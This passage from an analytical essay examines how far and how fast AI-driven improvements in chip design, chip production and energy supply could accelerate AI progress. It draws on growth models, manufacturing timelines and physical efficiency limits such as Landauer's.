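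Even if an AI could design a chip in an afternoon and get it right the first time, the samples would still take two to three months, the first volume batch three to four, and the training run three. The loop would take eight to ten months, plus the time to package, test and install the chips. A company could shorten it by skipping the samples, but it would risk a faulty batch.

Chip companies can cut some of the remaining time by spending more. They can already pay for express batches that arrive several weeks sooner. Negele's *Acceleration potential in the GPU design-to-manufacturing pipeline* examines the steps between a finished design and mass production in existing factories, and finds that companies could probably speed them up further by spending more than currently makes economic sense. If a few months' lead in AI became extremely valuable, much more of that spending would make sense.

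Companies can also start one design before they finish the last, so new chips can come out every year even if each takes three years to develop. But this doesn't shorten the loop, because engineers freeze a design long before the chip goes on sale, and an AI that improves after the freeze can do little to improve that chip.

Once production starts, a new design spreads quickly only if output is growing quickly. When the world's stock of AI computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, chips less than a year old provide about 70% of it. If the stock grew only 1.5-fold a year, chips that new would provide a third, and each improvement would take longer to affect AI.

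### Designs, machines and factories

The eight to ten months apply only to chips that existing factories can make. Some improvements need a new manufacturing process first. Intel gave early customers a preliminary design kit for its 18A process in September 2022 and the final kit in July 2024. It launched its first 18A processors in January 2026, 40 months after the preliminary kit, and must have started work on the process before it released that kit. According to Wong and colleagues, the customers closest to a chip manufacturer get access to a new process more than three years before production begins.

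New machines take even longer. Ord estimates that designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the current method of printing chips, would take decades. New factories take years to build, though robots might eventually build them faster.

Starting with new designs avoids these delays, but a company may make only limited progress through design alone. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) reports what interviewees in an earlier study of chip design expected from AI.

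| AI's ability | Gain in computing power per dollar | Speed-up in hardware progress |
|---|---|---|
| A specialised chip designer that thinks 100 times as fast as people | 1.5 to 4 times in one year | 2 to 4 times |
| Finds a perfect design for a graphics chip | 10 to 100 times or more, over two years | 4 to 14 times |

These are loose guesses. A hundredfold gain contains only twice as many doublings as a tenfold one, so the two ends of the last range should differ by a factor of two, but they differ by a factor of three and a half. The middle column is more informative. If even a perfect design would bring a gain of only one or two orders of magnitude, a loop that relied on new designs alone could exhaust those gains within a few cycles. Progress would then depend on new processes and machines, which take longer.

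### What AI has done for chip design so far

The chip-technology loop already exists on a small scale. Nvidia trains AI on its own chips and uses it to help design the next ones, and some of the resulting circuits are unusual but measurably better, according to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*. For each new manufacturing process, the company has to adapt a library of 2,500 to 3,000 standard circuit components. Nvidia says this used to take eight engineers ten months and that one graphics chip now does it overnight. But its chief scientist, William Dally, says in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job* that AI is still not close to designing a whole processor by itself.

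That saves 80 engineer-months, but it doesn't necessarily make the next chip arrive ten months sooner. If Nvidia receives a preliminary design kit years before production, the engineers could have adapted the library while others worked on the rest of the chip.

Google's AlphaChip, which places the blocks of a circuit, is more controversial because other researchers have disputed whether it beats conventional placement software. Its creators say it found curved and doughnut-shaped layouts that shorten wires and use less power, and that human designers would not have risked trying them. Two of its creators, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, have since founded the start-up Ricursive Intelligence. In *How Ricursive Intelligence's Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, published by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, they describe their goal as a loop in which AI designs more powerful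 chips, which in turn improve AI.

The companies that sell chip-design software report large gains too. Cadence claims up to ten times the productivity on some design and checking tasks, and says one checking procedure went from five weeks to less than a day. Synopsys claims that an AI workflow produced checked circuit descriptions up to 50 times as fast. Nvidia, TSMC and Synopsys report a 40- to 60-fold speed-up in some of the calculations used to design masks. Wang notes that each figure covers a selected task, with its own baseline and standard of success, and that none measures how much sooner a whole chip is finished.

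Wang then calculates how much such gains might speed up a whole project. The shares and speed-ups in the table are his assumptions, not measurements.

| Stage | Share of project time | Assumed speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and design | 15% | 4 times |
| Checking the design | 35% | 2 times |
| Integration and physical checks | 20% | 1.25 times |
| Manufacture and assembly | 20% | 1.03 times |
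| Testing the finished chip | 10% | 1.2 times |

With another 3% added for extra supervision, the project takes 68% as long as before, so it is about 1.5 times as fast. Wang's cautious case gives a speedup of about 1.2 times, and his optimistic case gives 2 times. Even if the first three stages took no time, the other two would still take 30% of the original time, so the project could be at most a little over three times as fast.

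*Design Conductor* makes the same point about chip development. To speed it up fully, an agent has to handle everything up to the file that goes to the factory, because any step left to people will hold up the rest. The paper's agent designed a processor that can run Linux at 1.5 GHz. That is impressive for a program working alone, but an AI chip is a much larger job. AMD's MI455X, for example, has 320 billion transistors on 12 pieces of silicon.

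To keep shortening the design stage, AI also has to improve faster than chips become more complex. Wong and colleagues estimate that chips become about 50% more complex each year while designers become 20% more productive, so each year's designs need about 25% more work. If AI doubled designers' productivity once, the growing workload would cancel the benefit in about three years.

### Fixed and shrinking cycles

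How much do these delays limit an explosion? The Jones equation lets a better technology speed up research immediately. Ord instead counts separate trips around the loop:

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

tₙ = T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ

- Aₙ is AI's level of ability after n trips.
- f(Aₙ) is the gain from the next trip, which depends on how good the AI already is.
- Tₙ is the generation time of trip n.
- tₙ is the total time that the first n trips take.

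Ord proves that growth is singular exactly when two conditions hold. AI's ability has to pass every level if the trips around the loop continue forever, and infinitely many trips have to fit into a finite time. The second condition is harder to meet because it requires the generation time to shrink towards zero.

In the example below, both loops start at a level of 1. Each trip around the fixed loop takes a year and adds the square of the current level. Each trip around the shrinking loop adds only 1 but takes half as long as the one before.

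| Trips | Fixed loop: time | Fixed loop: level | Shrinking loop: time | Shrinking loop: level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 2 | 12 months | 2 |
| 2 | 2 years | 6 | 18 months | 3 |
| 3 | 3 years | 42 | 21 months | 4 |
| 4 | 4 years | 1,806 | 22.5 months | 5 |
| 5 | 5 years | 3,263,442 | 23.25 months | 6 |

The fixed loop eventually outgrows any exponential because it multiplies the level by a larger factor each year. But it never reaches infinity, because it completes only a finite number of trips in any finite period. The shrinking loop improves very little per trip, yet it passes every finite level within 24 months.

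Successive trips around the hardware loop also have to shorten fast enough for growth to reach infinity in a finite time. In Moravec's slower example, each trip is shorter than the last, but their total time grows without limit, so growth never becomes infinite in a finite time, however large the gains.

By its fortieth trip, the shrinking loop would have reached a level of only 41, but it would have to go around in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. No chip factory could run that fast, so hardware feedback can't produce singular growth. It could still produce accelerating growth, even with a fixed delay, as long as each trip multiplies AI's ability by more than the previous trip did. An r well above 1 could have that effect until chips approached their limits.

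Ord thinks every loop probably has a minimum generation time, below which a trip around it can't be shortened. Some loops take seconds, as when an AI rewrites the program that lets it use tools, but they improve only a small part of the system and would soon run out of gains. Suppose each trip around the hardware loop doubles computing power, and the trips take 24 months, then 12, then 6, and can't get any shorter. Computing power would grow 1.4-fold a year at first, then twofold, then fourfold, and growth would stay at that rate instead of continuing to accelerate.

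He also gives a continuous version of the loop, in which the speed of progress today depends on how good AI was one generation time ago:

dA/dt at time t = f(A at time t − T)

In Forethought's bumpy scenario, software improves a thousandfold and then slows. If the burst lasts only a few months, the chips that arrive during it use designs that engineers finished before it began. The improved AI can start designing new chips at once, but with factories at today's speed, those chips would not produce better AI for at least eight to ten months. The slow period would last at least that long unless AI had already found ways to speed up chip production.

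### Could computing power double in a day?

Forethought thinks the loops could eventually become far faster than this. It cites an Epoch AI estimate that effective compute has been growing tenfold a year, or a thousandfold every three years. If effective compute doubled every day, a thousandfold gain would take ten days, which is about 100 times as fast. Forethought presents this as a conceivable theoretical limit, and says the fastest speed AI progress could really reach is hard to estimate well.

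For chip production, Forethought cites fruit flies, whose population can double within days. Each new fly has a brain, so a stock of computing hardware can already double that quickly in nature. Forethought acknowledges that a fly's brain can't run many different kinds of software, as a chip can, and that flexible hardware might take longer to make. But evolution probably hasn't found the fastest possible way to copy computing power, so machines designed for the purpose might be faster.

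The comparison shows that no law of physics requires months to make something that computes, but it is weak evidence about chip factories. Flies grow from food that other organisms have already made, while a chip industry that doubled every day would also have to double its supply of purified silicon, machines and power.

Ord's distinction between doubling time and generation time shows how much would have to change:

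doubling time = generation time ÷ number of doublings per trip

If each trip around the loop took 90 days, doubling every day would require 90 doublings per trip, or 27 orders of magnitude. That is more than Forethought thinks all three loops together could add with energy captured on Earth. If each trip brought a tenfold gain instead, it would have to take about 3.3 days to keep up daily doubling. Silicon wafers now spend roughly 30 times that long in the factory alone.

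Software could reach such a speed more easily, because developers can make and test some improvements to a trained system within a day. Forethought cites an estimate that selected improvements of this kind increased effective compute 5- to 30-fold. That is between two and five doublings, so AI would have to find another improvement as large every few days to keep up the pace. Forethought says it's hard to know whether chip technology could improve that quickly, but sees no obvious reason why it couldn't keep up with the other loops if factories could make chips in a day.

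### If software stops improving

Much slower hardware growth would still matter after a software slowdown. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that the world's AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If software efficiency also triples each year, effective compute grows 9.9-fold a year, or about 1.0 orders of magnitude. If software then stops improving but computing power keeps growing at the same rate, the gain falls to 0.52 orders of magnitude a year.

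So the pace roughly halves. A thousandfold gain, like the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, would take almost six years instead of three. If that pace held, the 11 orders of magnitude that Forethought thinks hardware could add would take about 21 years.

In the worst case, software progress stops completely. If software's r were 0.25, growing computing power would still keep software improving a third as fast as chips, for a total of 0.69 orders of magnitude a year. If r were 0.5, progress would not slow.

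The 3.3-fold annual growth rate is uncertain. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1, and at those rates 11 orders of magnitude would take between 18 and 26 years. More recently, in October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the whole stock grew at 2.5-fold a year, 11 orders of magnitude would take about 28 years.

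All these figures assume that companies keep buying more chips as well as better ones. OpenAI tripled its data-centre power in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing capacity grew about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. More efficient hardware therefore contributed only about 1.3-fold growth a year. For leading AI supercomputers, Superintelligence's *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months* reports that performance grew 2.5-fold a year and the number of chips grew 1.6-fold, so better chips contributed about 1.6-fold.

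If companies stopped increasing their purchases and relied on better chips alone, the computing power they bought each year would be only 1.3 to 1.6 times the previous year's, and an increase of 11 orders of magnitude would take between 55 and 90 years. Even this may be optimistic, because more powerful chips often cost more.

Investors also cannot keep up the current pace for 21 years. If chips improve 1.6-fold a year, the number of chips must double every year for total computing power to grow 3.3-fold, and after 21 years there would be millions of times as many. Cunningham and colleagues warn that electricity, capital or economic growth may limit computing power well before then. An AI company could postpone the slowdown by taking a larger share of the world's chips, but a company that started with a tenth of them could gain at most tenfold.

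Feedback could make the 21 years much shorter, depending on how fast the hardware loop can get. At a growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, computing power doubles about every seven months. The table again uses an r of just under 1.2, so each doubling takes 10% less time than the last until the doubling time reaches a minimum.

| Shortest possible doubling time | Time to gain 11 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
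| 7 months (no acceleration) | 21 years |
| 6 months | 18 years |
| 3 months | 10 years |
| 1 month | 6.5 years |
| No minimum | just under 6 years |

Lowering the minimum doubling time from seven months to three saves about eleven years, while going from a one-month minimum to none saves less than a year. The total time therefore depends much more on whether the doubling time can fall to about three months than on whether computing power could ever double in a day. If each trip around the loop still took ten months, computing power would have to grow tenfold per trip to double every three months.

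## Whether chip production can expand without human labour

At least half of the recent growth in AI computing power has come from more chips rather than better ones. Adding more chips requires more chip factories, power stations and mines. People still do much of the work of building and running these, and the number of people grows slowly. In the chip-production loop, robots would do this work, and factories can make more robots. Forethought gives this loop an 80% chance of accelerating progress by itself.

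### From copying machines to faster growth

Suppose 1,000 robots can build another 1,000 in a year, along with the factories they work in. The next year, 2,000 robots can build another 2,000. Doubling the machines doubles output, which economists call constant returns to scale, so the number of machines doubles every year. This corresponds to an r of exactly 1, where the growth rate stays constant.

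Suppose the growing workforce also finds better ways to build, making each robot 5% more productive after every doubling. Twice as many robots then produce 2.1 times as much, and each doubling takes about 5% less time than the last. Forethought thinks robots would probably improve robot technology at least a little. If copying works perfectly, any improvement is enough for growth to accelerate.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, allow for copying that works less well. In simplified notation, output in their model is

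Y = A × K^w

- Y is output.
- A is the level of technology.
- K is the stock of machines, including AI and robots.
- w measures how well output keeps up with the number of machines. If w is 1, doubling the machines doubles output.

Growth accelerates when r + w is above 1, where r is the returns to research on technology in general and w measures how much output rises as machines are added. Erdil and Besiroglu take an r of 0.32 from Bloom and colleagues' figures for the American economy. At that value, growth would accelerate even if doubling the machines raised output by only slightly more than 60%. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* argues that the case for self-improvement is stronger in physical industry than in software, because copying machines could supply most of the required total in industry, while research has to supply all of it in software.

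Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast the economy could grow if AI and robots replaced the workers but technology otherwise stayed the same. Using government tables of what 402 American industries bought from one another in 2017, he estimates that output could double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. Making the robots and chips ten times as expensive would barely change the result. If the economy reinvested only half of its output, doubling would take 20 months. *The industrial explosion* also estimates about one doubling a year for robot factories with current physical technology.

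The first doubling would take several years, because today's industry makes many consumer goods and very few robots. After that, the economy Binder describes would settle into steady exponential growth. Growth would accelerate further only if technology improved.

### Jobs that machines can't do

The argument assumes that machines can do all the physical work. Binder expects an AI that can do every remote job to be able to control robots too, because remote work already includes spatial reasoning and real-time control. Remote-controlled arms have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s, so machines can do skilled work under competent control. Robots could also be cheap, since a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would earn back its price in about six weeks.

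Remote-controlled arms are good evidence that robots can do some skilled jobs, but much weaker evidence that they can do every job in a chip factory quickly and reliably. Binder says that current AI is not close to the kind his argument requires.

He also considers what happens if people must still do one task in 20. Workers from the other 19 could move to the remaining one, so production could grow 20-fold before it needed more people. Erdil and Besiroglu's model gives a more general formula:

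largest possible increase in output = (1/f)^(1/(1−σ))

Here f is the share of tasks that only people can do, and σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. With f at 5%, output could rise 20-fold if σ were 0, about 70-fold at Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3, and 400-fold at 0.5. The formula assumes that people can switch jobs freely and that machines can do unlimited amounts of everything else.

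Production could expand by one to three orders of magnitude while a few jobs still needed humans, but growth would then slow to the pace at which the human workforce grows or becomes more productive. Binder thinks AI would probably have learned to do those jobs by then. If it hadn't, the chip-production loop would end far short of the 11 orders of magnitude that Forethought thinks hardware could add.

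### When one input cannot grow

Robots can build more robots, but they can't make more land. The growth model in *GATE* (2025), a paper from Epoch AI, allows for an input of this kind:

Y = A × T^(1−α−μ) × K^α × F^μ

- T is the amount of labour, whether people or AI do it.
- K is the stock of machines and buildings other than AI chips.
- F is the fixed input, such as land or natural resources.
- α and μ are the weights of K and F in production.

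Once AI can do all the labour, the economy can expand every input except F. If μ is 0.1, doubling those inputs raises output only 1.87-fold. The table shows how many new machines every 100 existing ones would build in a year, depending on how much technology improves each time the number of machines doubles.

| Number of machines | No fixed input, 5% improvement | Fixed input, 5% improvement | Fixed input, 10% improvement |
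|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 times as many | 163 | 81 | 130 |
| 1,000,000 times as many | 265 | 66 | 168 |

If technology improves by 5% with each doubling, growth accelerates when every input can grow but slows with the fixed input. Preventing that slowdown requires an improvement of more than 7.2% with each doubling. Erdil and Besiroglu's r of 0.32 corresponds to a 25% improvement, so by their figures, a fixed input would need a weight of about a third to stop growth from accelerating.

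This equation makes scarcity look mild because it assumes extra machines can always partly make up for missing land. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between land and everything else were 0.3, adding machines could never raise output above 2.7 times its starting level unless better methods reduced the need for land. A scarce input's weight in the equation therefore matters less than whether industry can find a substitute for it.

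Few inputs to chip production are fixed. According to Binder, there are enough minerals for an economy far larger than today's. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, but industry could switch to solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants. After that switch, output would double about every two years at today's costs, instead of every year. Energy supply is also limited, but the limit is far above present use.

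Some inputs can grow, but only slowly. In Binder's simulation of the build-out, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two years to double again. Chip factories take 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, according to *GATE*, and they need specialised equipment and materials that suppliers can't quickly make more of. These delays would slow growth for years, but each new power station or factory would still add to supply.

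### Better methods and scarcer materials

Even if no material runs out, miners use the richest deposits first, so each further tonne takes more work. Forethought replies that when raw materials have become scarce in the past, innovation has more than made up for it.

That record comes from an economy that grew by a few percent a year, which gave people decades to find new deposits and substitutes. An economy that doubles every year grows a thousandfold in ten years. Its AI researchers would be far more numerous, but they would still have to drill test holes and build trial plants.

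Fast growth may not require much innovation, though. Mining is only about 1% of output in Binder's calculation. If materials became ten times as hard to extract, mining would take up roughly a tenth of output, and growth would slow only a little. If they became a hundred times as hard, it would take up about half. Output could therefore keep growing fast as long as better methods prevented very large increases in difficulty. Accelerating growth is harder to achieve, because improvements in technology must more than offset any increase.

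### How AI would pay for more chips

AI's earnings can help pay for chip factories long before AI can build them. Cunningham and colleagues note that this economic feedback loop can run through a single company's revenue or through the output of the whole economy. A single company can buy more chips without raising their price much, but if every company tries to, prices rise until factories can make more.

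Cunningham and colleagues combine this economic feedback with the software loop. In simplified notation, their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

c × s + y × (t + d) + y × s × (e + k) > 1

- c is the percentage by which AI that is 1% more capable speeds up software research.
- s is the percentage by which AI's capabilities eventually improve when software research speeds up by 1%.
- y is the percentage by which AI that is 1% more capable raises output or revenue.
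- t and d are the percentages by which 1% more computing power for training and 1% more data improve AI's capabilities.
- e and k are the percentages by which 1% more chips for experiments and 1% more chips for running AI researchers speed up software research.

The first term is the software loop. In the second, AI's earnings pay for larger training runs and more data, which improve AI even if its algorithms stay the same. In the third, the earnings pay for chips that speed up software research.

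If software has reached its ceiling, faster research no longer improves AI, so s is zero. The first and third terms disappear, leaving only y × (t + d). The economic loop then depends entirely on larger training runs and more data.

Recent revenue gives a rough idea of whether that would be enough. If we measure AI's capabilities by effective compute, which makes t equal to 1, and ignore data, revenue has to more than double with each doubling of effective compute for growth to keep accelerating. According to 80,000 Hours, effective compute at the leading AI companies has been growing about tenfold a year, while revenue has grown four- to fivefold. Revenue has therefore doubled only 0.6 to 0.7 times for each doubling of effective compute, so earnings alone would not be enough. This estimate of y might be too high, because some of the revenue growth may have come from new customers, or too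 low, because businesses may take years to make full use of better AI.

Cunningham and colleagues give no estimate for the economy as a whole. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise their firms' output by 0.8% over the next three years. AI companies get most of their budgets from investors who expect large profits later, so most of today's spending on chips does not come from AI's earnings.

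Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how cheap AI labour would have to be for an economy to grow very fast by reinvesting its output, without any new technology. Growth would exceed 30% a year if

cost of one AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is now the share of output that the economy saves. Their central estimate of the computing power of a human brain implies a cost of about $15,000 per AI worker, so saving a fifth of output would be enough. If the brain does ten times as much computing, an AI worker would cost $150,000, and the economy would have to save everything it produced. The calculation leaves out the cost of robots. On the other hand, it assumes that chips never get cheaper.

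### Investment and growth in the GATE model

Epoch AI built GATE to simulate this kind of reinvestment in the world economy. Investment pays for chips and for hardware and software research. The resulting effective compute lets AI do more tasks, which raises output, and some of the output pays for further investment. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest, aiming to give people as much consumption as possible over time.

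In *GATE*, the cost of adding computing power rises more than quadratically with the pace of expansion. In one version of the model's cost equation, with an exponent of 3 and an adjustment parameter of one year, buying as much new computing power in a year as already exists costs 2.3 times the normal price per unit. Buying twice that amount costs 4.3 times the normal price per unit. The model also assumes that about 30% of computing hardware wears out or becomes obsolete each year, so the stock would roughly halve in two years if investors stopped buying.

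Even so, Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which announced the model, reports that the planner may spend more than 10% of world output on computing power, about 50 times the level of spending at the time. Economic growth in the model rises to between 2 and 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, were surprised by how little automation fast growth requires. Growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and it exceeds 30% once AI can do somewhere between 50% and 70%. In a more cautious version of their model, investors receive only part of the benefit of research and don't know how much AI will be able to automate, and workers can't change jobs. Growth still reaches 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it explodes near full automation.

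GATE's near-term predictions have already been far off. Its planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, compared with the $500 billion committed to OpenAI's Stargate project. The model also predicts economic growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. They can't say for certain why the investment figure is so far off. Epoch AI advises readers to use GATE for the general direction of change, not for precise forecasts.

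GATE is even less informative about whether robots could run the chip-production loop, because it doesn't include robots. It assumes that AI can replace all human labour without a body. It also has no separate limits on electricity or chip-making capacity, only the extra cost of expanding quickly. The model holds technology other than AI and chips fixed, which makes its growth slower than it might otherwise be. In models of this kind, growth often levels off after full automation, as it would in Binder's economy.

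### Growth while people still run the loop

The stock of AI chips, measured by computing power, has been doubling about every seven months. Binder's fully automated economy would take a year to double. The stock can grow faster than the economy, even without robots to build anything, because companies spend a rising share of the world's output on chips and each new chip is better than the last.

The share can't keep rising for long. A 50-fold rise, as in GATE, would let the number of chips double every year for less than six years. Companies have already used up part of that rise since Epoch AI published the figure in 2025.

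AI could also raise production while people still do the manual work. *The industrial explosion* estimates that AI could make workers about twice as productive by directing them, make organisations about three times as productive, and double the number of manual workers. Together, these changes would raise physical output roughly tenfold. If chips' share of that output also grew 50-fold, chip production could rise about 500-fold, or 2.7 orders of magnitude, before robots replaced people. Both figures are very uncertain, and the increase would happen only once.

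A fully automated economy could keep computing power growing after these sources ran out. If output doubled every year and chips kept improving 1.6-fold a year, computing power would grow 3.2-fold a year, almost exactly the recent rate. Building more of the same machines could therefore sustain this pace until resources ran short, even without better software or a shorter doubling time. For hardware growth to accelerate, AI would also have to improve the machines or speed up chip research.

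### A chip loop or a growing economy

One could reasonably object to Forethought calling this a chip loop, since it depends on so much of heavy industry. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill accept much of this objection. Chip production can't keep expanding without more energy, and AI may contribute mainly by adding labour throughout the economy.

The constant-returns argument works better for a whole economy than for a single industry. An economy makes nearly everything it uses, so it can double all its inputs together. A chip industry that doubled its own factories and robots would still depend on other industries for steel, chemicals and electricity. It could grow faster than those industries only by taking a larger share of their output, and once it took most of that output, it would grow no faster than they did.

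Automating chip production could still provide most of the acceleration at first. If a shortage of lithography machines limits every chip factory's output, robots that build those machines would speed up AI progress much more than robots that build houses.

Later, the link between industrial growth and AI progress could weaken. In Binder's calculation, the robots and chips that production needs are a small fraction of total output. An industrial economy could therefore double every year while making relatively few chips for AI research.

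## How many orders of magnitude hardware could add

Hardware feedback can speed up AI progress only while there is room to make chips better and to make more of them. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which carries a warning that it is a rough research note, estimates this room at about 11 OOMs. It measures both hardware loops in terms of energy. Better chips perform more operations per joule, and more chips let AI use more joules per second. Multiplying the two gives operations per second, which is computing power.

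| Possible gain | Factor | OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Chips of the present kind reach their efficiency limit | 200 | 2.3 |
| Chips of any kind reach Landauer's limit | 3 million | 6.5 |
| AI's share of the world's electricity rises from 0.1–0.3% to 10–30% | 100 | 2 |
| Solar power on Earth expands the energy supply | 3,000 | 3.5 |
| Solar power in space captures all the sun's output | 1 billion | 9 |

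The factor of 3 million already includes the factor of 200. Forethought gets 11 orders of magnitude by rounding 6.5 down to 6 for chip technology and 5.5 down to 5 for chip production on Earth. Without the rounding, the total would be almost 12.

### The limits of today's chips

Nearly all chips use CMOS circuits, in which transistors switch on and off by moving small electric charges. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient such chips could become. Almost all the unavoidable energy goes into switching transistors and charging the wires between them:

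E = N × (Q + C × L × V²)

- E is the energy one operation takes.
- N is the number of transistors that switch, between 30 and 3,000.
- Q is the energy lost each time a transistor switches.
- C is the capacitance of each metre of wire, or how much charge it takes up per volt.
- L is the average length of wire that each switch has to charge.
- V is the voltage, between 0.1 and 0.6 volts.

The low value of N comes from a bare circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers. It needs about 300 transistors, and roughly a tenth of them switch at a time. The high value allows for the control circuitry that a working chip also needs.

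Ho and his co-authors drew values at random from the range for each quantity and got a typical limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. Assuming, as they did, that a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, this limit is about 207 times the efficiency of NVIDIA's H100 chip. The range within one standard deviation is about 40 to 1,000 times.

Real chips may not reach this limit. The estimate counts only the short wires inside the unit that does the arithmetic, but fetching one bit from external memory now takes about 30 times as much energy as a 16-bit operation. However, Ho and colleagues leave out several technologies that might do better, including chips that compute inside their memory and chips that send signals as light.

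### Landauer's limit

Landauer's limit is the least heat a computer can release when it erases a bit. If a computer resets a memory cell to 0 whatever the cell held before, two possible states become one, so the cell's entropy, or disorder, falls. The second law of thermodynamics requires entropy somewhere else to rise by at least as much, and the computer has to give off heat:

E = k × T × ln 2

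Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature, E is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a joule is enough for about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures.

Forethought then estimates how many bits an operation erases. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers turns 16 bits into 8, which erases 8 bits. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps, which gives a limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Chips managed about 10¹³ when Forethought wrote the note, which leaves room for a 3-million-fold improvement.

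Ten erasures is very few. The 4-bit multiplier that Ho and colleagues use has 28 gates and adders, and an 8-bit one has about four times as many. An ordinary circuit overwrites all their outputs in the next calculation, so it erases more than 100 bits. A bit stored with only the minimum energy is also unreliable, because heat can randomly flip it. Ho and colleagues think reliable storage probably takes 10 to 100 times that energy.

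Together these two corrections remove two to three OOMs, leaving 3.5 to 4.5. The most favourable values Ho and colleagues consider for switching transistors give a similar figure, about 4.4 OOMs. So chip designers probably can't get all 6.5 OOMs from circuits that discard their intermediate results, however good the engineering.

Chicago Booth describes a study that applies Landauer's limit to whole tokens instead of operations, which gives a very different gap. If a token contains 12 bits, the minimum energy is about 3.4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, and today's chips use roughly 50 quintillion times as much, a gap of almost 20 OOMs. But this minimum covers only the bits in the finished token, not the huge number of operations a model performs to choose it. Better chips can reduce the energy each operation uses, but reducing the number of operations requires better software.

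### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only when a computer loses information. An ordinary AND gate outputs 1 if both of its input bits are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of three inputs, so the gate has lost information. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs. A reversible computer can therefore copy out its final answer, then clear its memory by running the calculation backwards instead of erasing the intermediate results.

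A reversible computer could in principle use less energy per operation than Landauer's limit allows for ordinary circuits, but the calculation takes extra steps and memory. Ho and colleagues say that designers would have to rework chips substantially, and that the methods are very hard to use in digital CMOS. Forethought mentions reversible computing as a way past its ceiling but doesn't estimate the gain.

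This makes the 6.5 OOMs an odd kind of limit. It is too high for ordinary circuits and possibly too low for reversible ones.

### Energy for more chips

To estimate how far chip production could grow, Forethought starts with AI's share of the world's electricity. It says data centres used 1% to 1.5% of that electricity and AI accounted for 10% to 20% of data centres' use, which puts AI's share at 0.1% to 0.3%. Forethought thinks this share could rise a hundredfold, and it assumes that solar power on Earth could expand the energy supply 3,000-fold.

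That second factor is extremely ambitious. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) puts human energy use at roughly 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Multiplying that use by 3,000 would take 30% of the sunlight, which would require covering the entire planet with 30%-efficient solar panels.

A hundredfold expansion is easier to imagine. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that it would need the sunlight falling on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts, though panels that converted a fifth of the light would need five times the area. They estimate that solar plants on this scale would need about 20 billion tonnes of copper, three times the known and estimated resources. They expect better mining to extract copper from poorer rock, or engineers to find substitutes.

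Earth catches about one part in two billion of the sun's light, so collecting the rest in space would add another 9 OOMs. No law of physics rules this out, but it would take an industry vastly larger than today's. These extra OOMs matter only if hardware feedback has already progressed very far.

The published totals for software and hardware together vary slightly. The note gives 23 OOMs with energy captured on Earth and 32 with all the sun's energy. The figures in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* add up to 24 and 33. The hardware figures are the same in both, but Forethought puts the room for software at 12 OOMs in the note and 13 in the paper. The paper's abstract gives a looser range of 20 to 30 OOMs.

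### The room left in 2026

NVIDIA publishes specifications for a 100-megawatt data centre filled with its newest system, Vera Rubin. Dividing the site's peak operations per second by 100 million watts gives its overall efficiency. The table compares this efficiency with the limit that Ho and colleagues estimate, scaled to each numerical precision.

| Precision | Operations per joule | Limit for present kind of chip | Possible improvement |
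|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.6 × 10¹² | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 180 times |
| 8-bit | 7 × 10¹² | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 170 times |
| 4-bit | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 340 times |

The room for improvement is still about what it was for the H100, partly because the Vera Rubin figures include power for the rest of the site, while the H100 figure covers only the chip. But progress is slow even when only the chips are compared. A Rubin chip performs about four times as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100, but it draws 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts, according to AgentWiki, or about three times as much power. Its efficiency at 16 bits is therefore only 1.2 to 1.6 times the H100's.

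Much of the advertised improvement in AI chips comes from using less precise numbers, and there is little room to go below 4 bits. But measuring only operations per joule leaves out some real gains. NVIDIA projects that Vera Rubin will produce up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as its predecessor on one model, far more than the increase in arithmetic can explain.

Measured against Landauer's limit, 7 × 10¹² 8-bit operations per joule leaves 6.6 OOMs, practically the same as Forethought's 6.5.

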